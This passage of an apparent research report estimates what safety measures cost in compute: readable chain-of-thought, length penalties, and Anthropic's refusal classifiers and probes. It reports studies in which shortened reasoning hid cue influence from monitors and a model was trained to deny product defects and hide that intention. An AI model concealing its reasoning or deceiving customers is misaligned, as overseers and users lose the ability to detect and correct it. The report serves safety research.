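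| Parameters of the 10^25 model, relative to the 10^24 model | Ratio of inference FLOP | e |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 14.4 | 0.9 |
| 3.2 times | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.44 | 6.3 |

The last row describes a developer who puts all the extra compute into model size and none into data, which is unlikely at present. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the compute-optimal size, so the actual training equivalent may lie between the first two rows. For a 20% inference overhead, those rows give 17% and 32%. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that tokens are an imprecise proxy for compute.

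Other uncertainties are about as large. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models into bands half an order of magnitude wide, so two models from bands one order apart could differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders. At those extremes, e in tokens would be 0.4 or 1.3. The training compute of most closed models is itself an estimate. The comparison also mixes developers and release dates. If the models with more training compute are also newer and have better algorithms, part of their advantage comes from the algorithms, and the true e is higher than measured.

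Two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, avoid several of these problems. They were released on the same day, and the larger one took nine times the training compute. Both are mixture-of-experts models, with 3.6 and 5.1 billion active parameters, so the larger one uses only 1.4 times as much compute per token. Ruiloba Portilla compared how much each gained from a higher reasoning setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, an easier test of agents, the smaller model gained more. The slope b can therefore differ by a factor of five between two closely related models on the same task, and e also differs unless the training slope differs in the same proportion.

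### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Ord's exchange rate of 2 between inference and reinforcement learning comes mainly from charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, a 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per order of magnitude. A 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per order, so the gain per order was 1.8 times as large for inference. OpenAI's chart for o3 covers four orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning compute, over which the score rose from 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per order.

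Ord checked the estimate by comparing finished models. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third of the tokens to match o1's scores. On two other tests, GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens. That would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has not published the actual increase.

In reply, Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its original chart, and that Ord was reading slopes from only a few points. Ord cites a later version of the chart that shows relative compute. Epoch's other objection, which matters more for the size of e, is that in a much smaller-scale study, one reinforcement learning algorithm improved scores more than twice as fast per order of magnitude of compute as another. If developers have since doubled the slope in this way, e falls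 from 2 to 1. Epoch also notes that Ord counts only longer reasoning as inference, while sampling several answers could add more, which would raise e again.

The rate, measured against total training compute, rises with the share that goes to reinforcement learning. Ord supposes, for example, that the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. That is 9% more training for the same benefit as half an order of magnitude of inference, an e of 0.07. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and e is about 1.5. A chart from xAI suggested that the company had reached equal compute for the two stages with Grok 4 in July 2025. Developers of early reasoning models could make up for added inference compute with very little extra training compute, but this opportunity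 disappears as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the budget.

Reinforcement learning may also reduce what repeated sampling can add. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* divided fixed compute budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning for models of 20 to 680 million parameters. More reinforcement learning kept raising the share of problems solved on the first attempt. For the larger models, however, the share solved in at least one of 16 attempts stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and more pretraining could raise it further. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly helps a model solve in one attempt what it could already solve in sixteen, so the other fifteen attempts add less. The value of e for repeated sampling would then be lower after reinforcement learning.

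Comparisons between reasoning models of different ages can be misleading, because training methods improve quickly. In April 2025, according to Epoch AI, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Training cut the number of tokens needed by nearly a factor of ten, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of this came from more training compute and how much from better methods.

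### What very large inference budgets achieve

The most extensive measurements of the slope b for recent models come from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, covering 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt at a task on the main benchmarks and up to 100 million on one of the cybersecurity tests. When the text grew too long for a model to process, the model replaced earlier parts with a summary. Each model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. It made five attempts at each task in which it was told whether each answer was right, and five in which it was told only that its answer had been saved.

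The researchers report how much the average score rose between the largest budget evaluators typically use and their own limit. These ranges differ greatly in width, so the last column of the table gives the average gain per order of magnitude of budget.

| Benchmark | Subject | Token budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
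| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's slope is nearly as steep as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving when their tokens ran out. Its raw figures look almost flat only because the typical budget was already close to the limit. HealthBench's slope is about a hundredth of FrontierMath's. If a tenfold increase in training compute raised every benchmark score by ten points, e would be 1.2 for FrontierMath and 0.01 for HealthBench. The true training slopes are unknown because the study did not vary training compute. The averages also hide wide differences between models, and the study used only 12 FrontierMath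 problems.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as having reached a plateau if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rose by less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. Every model reached a plateau on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens, while all ten models tested on a set of short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, reached a plateau early, while later models mostly kept improving. Results for SWE-Bench Pro followed no clear pattern. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, both reached a plateau, probably because Sonnet 4.5 could get no further and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. In both cases e is close to zero, but improving Sonnet 4.5's result would take more training, whereas Mythos Preview had little left to gain.

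Newer models made better use of large budgets, mainly because they could solve more of the tasks. The researchers counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts. The number of tasks within reach grew with each generation on all six benchmarks, and on most of them most of the growth came from harder tasks. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently, except on HealthBench. They needed fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks, with no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. An exchange rate estimated on one generation may therefore be too low for the next, particularly on hard problems, where b has been rising.

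The protocol also affects the slope. On Humanity's Last Exam, extending the budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they weren't. Ordinary users can rarely tell a model whether its answer is correct, so the lower figure is more relevant to a deployed system. Even that figure is generous, because the study gave credit for any correct submission, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks.

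### Hard questions and easy ones

Task difficulty affects the exchange rate even within a single benchmark. *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026) compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger at equal total compute. The larger model uses more compute in training and for each answer, so the smaller one could use the difference to revise its answers or search for better ones. When the models generated few tokens in use relative to the number in pretraining, this difference allowed much more inference per answer, and the smaller model generally won. When they generated many, the smaller model still won on easy questions, but the larger one won on hard ones.

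These results put limits on e. Let R be the number of tokens generated in use, before any extra work, divided by the number in pretraining. If training takes 6N FLOP per token and inference takes 2N, the smaller model can use 14 + 39/R times its normal inference compute at equal total compute. When R is 0.1, this is 404 times, or 29 times what the larger model uses for inference. The smaller model then does better if 29 times the inference compute improves performance more than 14 times the training compute, which requires e above log 14 / log 29, or about 0.8. When R is 10, the smaller model can use only 1.28 times as much inference compute as the larger one, and it does better only if e is above almost 11. Nearly any estimate in the literature is therefore compatible with the larger model doing better at high volume. The smaller model's success on easy questions at high volume is more informative,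 because it suggests that extra training helped very little on those questions.

Using inference compute well also raises b. Snell found that a system that chose its method based on each question's difficulty could match best-of-n sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute. One kind of search improved answers to questions of medium difficulty but, with a large budget, made answers to easy questions worse, probably because it found answers that the scoring model overrated. In such a case b is negative, and a safety constraint that left less compute for the search would improve the answers.

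Forethought suggests two signs that a task will benefit from more inference compute: people solve it by methodical reasoning, and it takes them a long time. Both apply to mathematics and programming, the subjects of most of the studies above. Estimates of e from these subjects are probably too high for tasks that depend on knowledge or quick judgement, which make up much of what people ask of AI systems.

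### How far the trade extends

Each way of trading between training and inference compute has its own limit. A tree search must include at least one position. Repeated sampling stops helping when the model cannot solve the remaining problems. Training a smaller model on more data is limited because, under the Chinchilla law, the loss of a model with N parameters stays above E + A/N^α however much data it is trained on. A model below a certain size can therefore never match the original. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that this size is about 30% of the compute-optimal size, which would reduce inference compute by at most half an order of magnitude, less than the 0.7 orders of magnitude in Villalobos and Atkinson's table.

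Combining techniques can save more compute, but the savings add up only if the techniques work in different ways. Pruning and training a smaller model on more data both reduce the number of parameters, so using one leaves less for the other to remove. Villalobos puts the total range for combinations at two to three orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI likewise says that training and inference compute can often be traded over a few orders of magnitude.

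These limits weaken some of the larger extrapolations. Forethought gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27. This assumes an e of 0.75 across four orders of magnitude of inference compute. The essay says that many techniques plateau well before that, but also that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini on a set of visual puzzles. These are two different models, so the comparison doesn't show that either could have used the whole range.

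Most safety constraints need only a small part of the span. A 20% overhead is 0.08 orders of magnitude and a doubling is 0.3, so the exchange rate at the developer's current position matters much more than the distance to the limit. For the kinds of reasoning on which extra inference compute helps, most of the evidence is compatible with an e between 0.5 and 1.5, counted in FLOP. A 20% overhead is then equivalent to 10% to 31% more training compute, and a doubling is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.4 to 2.8. For a developer who can respond only by training a smaller model on still more data, e may be around 2, while on tasks such as those in HealthBench it is close to zero.

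## Longer and more legible reasoning

People, or other models acting as monitors, can check a reasoning model's chain of thought for deception or improper influence before they rely on the answer. Readable reasoning uses more tokens because a reader often needs steps that the model can skip and still answer correctly. Developers can train models to reason more briefly, often with little or no loss of accuracy. If a developer declines to do this in order to keep the reasoning readable, the constraint's inference overhead is the number of tokens that briefer reasoning would have saved.

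In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, for example, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to shorten its reasoning and gave it a ten-option multiple-choice question about neural networks. The model noted that many of the options were false, identified the true one and stopped. After further training meant to make its reasoning more informative, it went through the other nine and gave reasons for rejecting several. Both versions chose the same answer, so a reward for correct answers alone would not favour the longer text.

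### How a length penalty works

A length penalty lowers the reward a model earns for long attempts during reinforcement learning. The simplest penalty is a cut-off, which gives no reward to any attempt that exceeds a fixed number of tokens, even if it was heading for the right answer.

Kimi k1.5's developers instead compare the lengths of attempts at the same problem. If three attempts, all correct, take 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, their rewards change by +0.5, 0 and −0.5, multiplied by a weight the developers choose. Wrong attempts can lose reward for being long but never gain any for being short.

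Length penalties can easily damage a model. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied the Kimi penalty from the start of training on logic puzzles. Responses quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable, because the model stopped exploring longer solutions before it had learned to solve the puzzles. Their method, Short-RL, penalises only correct attempts, and only while accuracy is close to the best level reached so far. On the logic puzzles, it also ignores the first 200 tokens by which an attempt exceeds the shortest correct one.

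Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, blame the learning algorithm for most of the accuracy lost in earlier work. At the start of training with a simple length cut-off, nearly half of the problems earned no reward on any of 16 attempts, so the model learned mainly from problems it could already solve briefly. The algorithm also discarded many updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Liu and colleagues dropped problems on which every attempt had the same reward, discarded fewer updates, and scaled rewards across a batch of problems instead of one problem at a time. With these changes, the cut-off shortened the responses of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by over 70% without reducing its accuracy.

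### From tokens saved to an overhead

Suppose that training can cut a share s of the tokens at equal accuracy. The shortened model then uses 1 − s times as many tokens as before, so a developer who keeps the full reasoning has an overhead of

r = 1/(1 − s)

A 40% cut gives r = 1.67, a 67% overhead. The overhead is larger than 40% because it is measured against the shortened model, which a competitor could deploy. For an exchange rate e between 0.5 and 1.5, the training-compute equivalent r^e is between 1.29 and 2.15.

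The table applies this to models whose accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Three of these are from *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, in which Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained seven models in Alibaba's open Qwen3 family and tested them on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition.

| Study | Model | Cut in tokens | r | Training equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 70% | 3.3 | 1.8 to 6.1 |
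| Yuan and colleagues | DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 45% | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47% | 1.9 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 28% | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15% | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.3 |

In the finished Short-RL models, responses were 45% shorter for mathematics and 80% shorter for logic. The better-known figures of 33% for mathematics and 40% for logic are reductions in average response length over the course of training. The logic model's accuracy also rose from 79% to 93%, so the comparison is not between equally accurate models, and the r of 4.9 calculated from its token counts is, if anything, too low.

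The averages over training matter because longer responses also raise the compute used for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning is half of all training compute before any shortening, cutting its tokens by 33% reduces the total by about a sixth, so keeping full-length reasoning multiplies training compute by 1.2. With r = 1.8 and e = 1, the combined training-compute equivalent is about 2.2.

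The overhead may be smaller for large models. The biggest thinking model in Wu and colleagues' study saved the least, but they trained it for only 120 steps, compared with 1,440 for the 4-billion-parameter instruct model, so longer training might have saved more. The evidence from gpt-oss-120b is clearer. Anwar and colleagues shortened its reasoning on the GPQA Diamond science questions by 70%, but accuracy fell from 50.4% to 44.3%. On AIME problems, a 53% cut lowered accuracy from 78% to 59%. A model that is already concise has less to save at equal accuracy, and gpt-oss-120b's median reasoning on AIME before compression was about 2,600 tokens, far below the 14,800 that the largest Qwen3 thinking model averaged after compression.

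Shortening the reasoning can also remove abilities that an average score doesn't measure. Wu and colleagues found that the 30-billion-parameter instruct model's average score on AIME stayed the same after shortening, but the share of problems it solved in at least one of eight attempts fell from 83% to 77%, or two problems out of 30. They also found that aggressive length penalties helped when the model was limited to 2,000 tokens and hurt when the limit was 32,000. A developer who relies on repeated sampling or very long reasoning would therefore give up less by keeping the reasoning long.

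But shorter reasoning leaves more compute for extra attempts. Liu and colleagues ran several short responses in parallel and reported 27% higher accuracy on AIME than the original model achieved in the same time. The comparison holds time constant rather than compute, so it doesn't give an exchange rate, but it shows how a competitor could turn the saving into performance.

The formula for r also assumes that reasoning accounts for all inference compute. If it accounts for 80%, a 40% cut in reasoning saves 32% overall, and r is 1.47 instead of 1.67. The difference is larger for agents that spend much of their compute reading files and web pages.

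### What a monitor misses when reasoning is short

The safety value of the longer text depends on what shorter reasoning leaves out. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and the open model Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They compared a cut-off, the Kimi penalty, and a method that states a target length in the prompt and penalises departures from it. They then added cues to new questions and tested whether a monitor model, reading only the chain of thought, could tell when a cue had changed the answer. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the monitor flags the influenced answers and not the others.

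In one test, the model gave advice after seeing evidence of the user's views, and could adjust the advice to please the user. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even where the reasoning was 70% shorter. Even the shortest chains of thought opened with a sentence or two summarising the user's profile and relating the answer to it.

The other test used 150 medical questions with a misleading sentence as a cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. For most trained models, the score fell by 0.1 or less. With a target of 512 tokens, however, it fell by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. Among its responses that gave the answer the cue suggested, the monitor classified 40% as ignoring the cue, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but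 presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument, so the response gave the monitor no indication that the cue had caused the answer.

These losses tracked how much the reasoning was shortened relative to the original model's, not how many tokens were left. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B trained with the cut-off, but it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A rule that sets the same minimum length for every model would therefore protect some models much better than others.

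Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested how much reading a model's chain of thought for one case helps an observer predict its answer to a similar one. Shortening the reasoning reduced this benefit in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models had become less consistent. For example, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes for 91% of patients in the diabetic range, about half of those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor. More explanation would not have made these answers predictable, so the loss here was more in the model's reliability than in its text. The effect also depended on the shortening method. The Kimi penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning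 by 65% and made it slightly more useful to the observer.

All three models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the tests involves long tasks with tools. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tried a benchmark in which agents pursue hidden objectives, but even 32-billion-parameter models could not complete its tasks reliably enough. Frontier models can also do more reasoning without writing it down, so a penalty might hide more of the important steps than it does in a small model.

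### The price of a point of detection

The medical test allows a rough estimate of the compute needed for each hundredth of detection score. Lewis-Lim and colleagues state the 70% cut only for the advice test. If Qwen3-4B's reasoning shrank by as much on the medical questions and its accuracy held, full-length reasoning has an r of 3.3 and keeps 25 hundredths of the detection score. If the extra compute is spread evenly, each hundredth takes about 5% more inference compute, which is equivalent to 2% to 7% more training compute. Keeping all 25 is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.8 to 6.1. On the advice test, the same extra tokens improved detection by almost nothing, so the compute needed per hundredth has no upper limit there.

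An even spread is probably wrong, because the first reductions in length do little harm. Anwar and colleagues measured gpt-oss-120b at three stages of compression. A judge model scored its reasoning from 0 to 4 for whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer, and the researchers combined the two scores into one monitorability score. The table shows how the compute needed for a tenth of a point of monitorability on the science questions changes with length.

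| Median reasoning tokens | Monitorability score | Extra tokens per tenth of a point | Training equivalent per tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 261 to 367 | 3.48 to 3.62 | 28% | 1.13 to 1.45 |
| 367 to 881 | 3.62 to 3.79 | 64% | 1.28 to 2.10 |

These figures leave out the benefit of higher accuracy, which also rose with length, from 44.3% to 46.5% and then to 50.4%, so the net compute overhead is lower. The score measures how complete the text looks to a judge, which may differ from how often a monitor catches misbehaviour.

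Because the overhead rises with length, a developer would usually do better to accept some compression than none. If a competitor cuts tokens by 70% and a more cautious developer cuts them by 40%, the cautious developer's overhead is r = 0.6/0.3 = 2, compared with 3.3 for a developer who cuts nothing. At e = 1, the training equivalent also falls from 3.3 to 2. On Qwen3-8B, the cut-off shortened reasoning by 42% with no measurable loss for the observer who predicts the model's answers, so a developer could keep most of the safety benefit with well below the full overhead.

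### Length and legibility

Long reasoning is not necessarily easy to read. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) treats conciseness as one part of legibility, along with avoiding repetition and changes of direction. It cites evidence that wordy reasoning is harder for weaker models to oversee and puts more strain on human readers. A length penalty that removes only repetition could therefore both reduce inference compute and improve oversight.

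Much of the length seems unnecessary for accuracy. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared pairs of solutions that followed the same plan but differed in length. In ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy, because models write more when they have trouble with a problem. Among solutions with the same plan, length had almost no relation to accuracy for independently trained reasoning models. Longer versions did help a DeepSeek model, and those versions more often contained steps that checked the result. This fits the finding that training can remove many tokens with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a monitor needs those tokens.

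The overhead of a readability rule thus depends on how the developer writes it. A ban on all length penalties keeps the repetition as well as the informative steps. A rule that requires the model to name what influenced its answer might add only one sentence. If that sentence has 50 tokens and the shortened reasoning has 500, r is 1.1, which is equivalent to 5% to 15% more training compute.

### Readability from training

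If training can make reasoning more readable without making it longer, the extra compute is spent in training rather than at inference and needs no conversion. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined earlier reports that monitorability improves by itself during reinforcement learning for correct answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-4B on mathematics, code, science and instruction following. Monitorability usually rose in the first 300 steps and then levelled off, but the gain depended on the training data. Training Qwen3-4B on science made it slightly less monitorable on science questions.

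Instruction-following data helped most. After 600 steps on the other subjects, another 600 steps on instruction following raised the best monitorability score (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the DeepSeek model. If the extra steps use as much compute as the first 600, they double the reinforcement learning compute. This raises total training compute by 10% if reinforcement learning was a tenth of the total and by 50% if it was half. However, training the small DeepSeek model on instruction following alone made it substantially worse at other tasks.

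Xiong and colleagues found that allowing longer reasoning could reduce monitorability. When they raised the small model's response limit during mathematics training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29, while performance improved slightly. For this model, the shorter limit would have reduced inference compute and improved monitorability, with slightly lower performance.

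These gains may partly reflect the test's design, which hides cues in the question. The highest-scoring models paid more attention to the question and less to their own reasoning when they answered. A model that closely follows the question can score well even if its stated reasoning has little effect on its answer. The monitor, with 32 billion parameters, was also much larger than the models whose reasoning it read, whereas a developer may have to monitor a frontier model with a weaker one. Scores were lower on harder problems, which frontier developers care about most.

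Anwar and colleagues train directly for readability. For each question, the model produces several pairs of reasoning and output. Reasoning earns more reward the more probable it makes its own output, relative to that output's average probability across all the reasoning sampled for the question. Vague reasoning that could lead to any of the outputs therefore earns little. The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning and limits how much the outputs that follow from a given text can change, which discourages the model from developing a private code.

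Applied to the most compressed version of gpt-oss-120b, this training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions while keeping 80% of the token saving. The retrained model used about 1.5 times as many tokens as the compressed model (384/261), whereas the original used 3.4 times as many. But judging by the researchers' data, compressing less would have worked about as well. The half-compressed model used 367 tokens and scored 3.62, compared with 384 tokens and 3.66 after full compression and retraining, with almost the same accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the scores were equal at nearly equal lengths, and on AIME the retrained model scored lower with slightly more tokens. Applying the method to the original, uncompressed model lengthened its reasoning on the science questions by 44% and raised the score by only 0.05.

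Their evidence is better where the problem was concealment rather than brevity. Another version of gpt-oss-120b had learned to deny product defects to customers and to hide this intention in its reasoning. A monitor caught 39.5% of the deceptive responses before retraining and 93.1% after 700 steps. The reasoning did not get longer, averaging about 122 tokens. The model also denied defects in 24.5% of cases, down from 55.6%. Rewarding it only for writing more tripled the length of its reasoning, but the monitor then caught just 38.8% of the deceptive responses.

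In another experiment, 100 steps of training shortened a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning by 11% on requests for harmful information. A monitor's accuracy at predicting whether the response would be safe, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 64% to 75%. On this narrow task r was about 0.9, so the training reduced inference compute.

The training method scores every output against every piece of reasoning for the same question, so eight attempts require 64 scores, and the compute required rises quickly with larger groups. The training can also damage capability if developers relax the limit on changes in output. Without that limit, accuracy on the science questions fell from 46.6% to 27.4%, average reasoning grew from 515 to 1,931 tokens, and the monitorability score fell. That version would be worse on both cost scales.

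For frontier models, the main uncertainty is whether readability gained in this way would last. Anwar and colleagues have not established how well it holds up under further training or when a model deliberately tries to evade a monitor, and they leave long agent tasks to future work. If later reinforcement learning undid the gains, a developer would have to repeat the readability training, and use the training compute it requires, for each new version.

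## Refusal checks and monitoring

Readable reasoning helps safety only if a person or model examines it, and in a large AI system models do most of this monitoring. Monitors use their own compute, as do refusal checks, which screen requests and answers and block those that break the developer's rules. Neither changes the guarded model, so the inference overhead r is 1 plus the checker's compute divided by the model's.

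### How a check adds compute

The compute a check adds depends on the checker's active parameter count and the number of tokens it processes, both relative to the guarded model, and on the share of traffic it checks.

extra compute = size ratio × token ratio × share of traffic

A checker with a tenth of the model's parameters that processes every token of every conversation adds 10% to inference compute. If it processes only the users' requests, and these contain three quarters of the tokens, it adds 7.5%. If it also runs on only one conversation in five, it adds 1.5%. Tokens the checker generates count too, so a checker that reasons at length before its verdict can process more tokens than the model does, giving a token ratio above 1.

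Input usually matters more than output here. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) notes that input tokens make up the vast majority of all tokens processed, which is one reason it concentrates on checks of the request.

A checker that scores an answer while the model is still writing it could process the same text many times. Suppose a request has 4,000 tokens, the answer has 1,000, and the checker runs after every 100 tokens of the answer. If it started from the beginning each time, it would process 45,500 tokens, about nine times the length of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic avoids this by storing and reusing the results for earlier tokens. In this example, that would keep the total near 5,000.

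### The expected overhead of two stages

Developers can reduce the share of traffic that an expensive checker sees by having a cheap detector screen everything first and pass on only doubtful cases. Let c₁ be the detector's compute as a fraction of the guarded model's, c₂ the same fraction for the expensive classifier, and f the share of traffic that the detector passes on. Every query needs the detector and a share f also needs the classifier, so

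r = 1 + c₁ + f × c₂

For example, suppose a detector adds 1% to inference compute, a classifier would add 25% if run on all traffic, and f is 10%. The extra compute is 1% + 0.1 × 25%, or 3.5%. With an exchange rate e between 0.5 and 1.5, the training-compute equivalent r^e is an increase of 2% to 5%. Running the classifier on all traffic would be equivalent to an increase of 12% to 40%.

The extra compute cannot fall below c₁, the detector's own compute, however few cases the detector passes on. In one version of Anthropic's system, the detector was about a third of the classifier's size and passed on about 10% of traffic. The extra compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the classifier's, and the detector accounted for 77% of it. A detector that passed on nothing harmless would have saved only the other 23%.

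Cunningham and colleagues calculate f from harmless queries alone because they assume harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic. A developer should also measure f in tokens. If the detector passes on 5% of conversations but these contain 20% of the tokens, the classifier uses four times the compute estimated from a count of conversations.

### Anthropic's figures from 2025 to 2026

Sharma and colleagues reported a 23.7% overhead and a 0.38-point rise in refusals in 2025. An earlier prototype had used more compute and refused too many harmless requests. In a simpler arrangement described by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku filters requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and raises inference costs by about 25%.

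A linear probe can check for harmful text by reusing activations, the intermediate numbers that the guarded model already computes as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the text appears. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calculates the compute for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all of these activations takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 FLOP per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion FLOP per token, about 21,000 times as much.

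Cunningham and colleagues compared several versions. The best probe scores each token, keeps a running average in which the newest score has half the weight, and takes the highest value the average reaches. Averaging over the whole request worked worse, because a short dangerous passage in a long text barely changed the result. Another version appends a question about whether the request is harmful and applies the probe to the end of that question, so the full model has to process the extra text. They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, which reuses all the earlier layers and adds only one layer of compute.

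On a fixed set of test requests, the retrained layer detected harmful ones about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% of the model's compute. The two better probes did better than a classifier that used 2% and worse than one that used 9%. The separate classifiers might have done better with longer training, so the comparison may slightly favour the new methods. Anthropic keeps its models' designs confidential, and the overheads for the retrained layer and the running-average probe are illustrative.

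Anthropic's current approach combines a probe with a separate classifier. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the combination would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The same classifier adds a larger percentage to a model that uses less compute per token, so the two figures may not both apply to either model.

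| Check | Extra inference compute | Equivalent extra training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | 23.7% | 11% to 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 25% | 12% to 40% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 2% to 6% |
| Probe with an added question | 3% | 1.5% to 4.5% |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.15% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | about 1% | 0.5% to 1.5% |

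For overheads this small, the training-compute equivalent is close to e times the overhead, so uncertainty about e changes it little in absolute terms. At a 1% overhead, the lowest and highest values of e give equivalents that differ by one percentage point of training compute.

The larger equivalents may be too low for conversations with long inputs. Most measurements of e come from tasks with short questions and long answers, where nearly all inference compute goes into the answer. If answers instead account for half of inference compute, the extra 23.7% that the 2025 classifiers used would be enough to make answers 47% longer. If e describes the gain from longer answers, this is equivalent to 21% to 79% more training compute.

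### What made the cost fall

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the compute of successive designs with that of an earlier pair of classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. These percentages are therefore relative to the old classifiers' compute, not the guarded model's. The 50% figure follows from a statement that the updated classifier alone reduced compute threefold.

| Design | Compute relative to the earlier pair | Change |
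|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100% | |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 150% | 1.5 times as much |
| The same, with newer models and a faster pipeline | about 50% | a third |
| Small classifier screens first | 27.8% | divided by 1.8 |
| Probe screens first | 3.5% | divided by 7.9 |

The first change increased compute use, because Anthropic replaced the small model that scored answers with a larger one that scores each answer together with its request. Ordinary engineering then saved more than the two-stage arrangement did at first. By the formula, putting a small classifier in front should have cut compute use by a factor of 1/0.43, or about 2.3. The observed factor was 1.8, perhaps because the published sizes and shares are rounded.

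The largest saving came from the probe, which made c₁ almost zero. It also passed on less, about 5.5% of traffic. In units of the classifier's compute, the cost fell from 0.43 to 0.055, a factor of 7.9, which matches the reported reduction. The final figure is also consistent with Anthropic's estimate for Opus 4.0, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. (This assumes that the earlier pair would take the same share of compute on both guarded models.)

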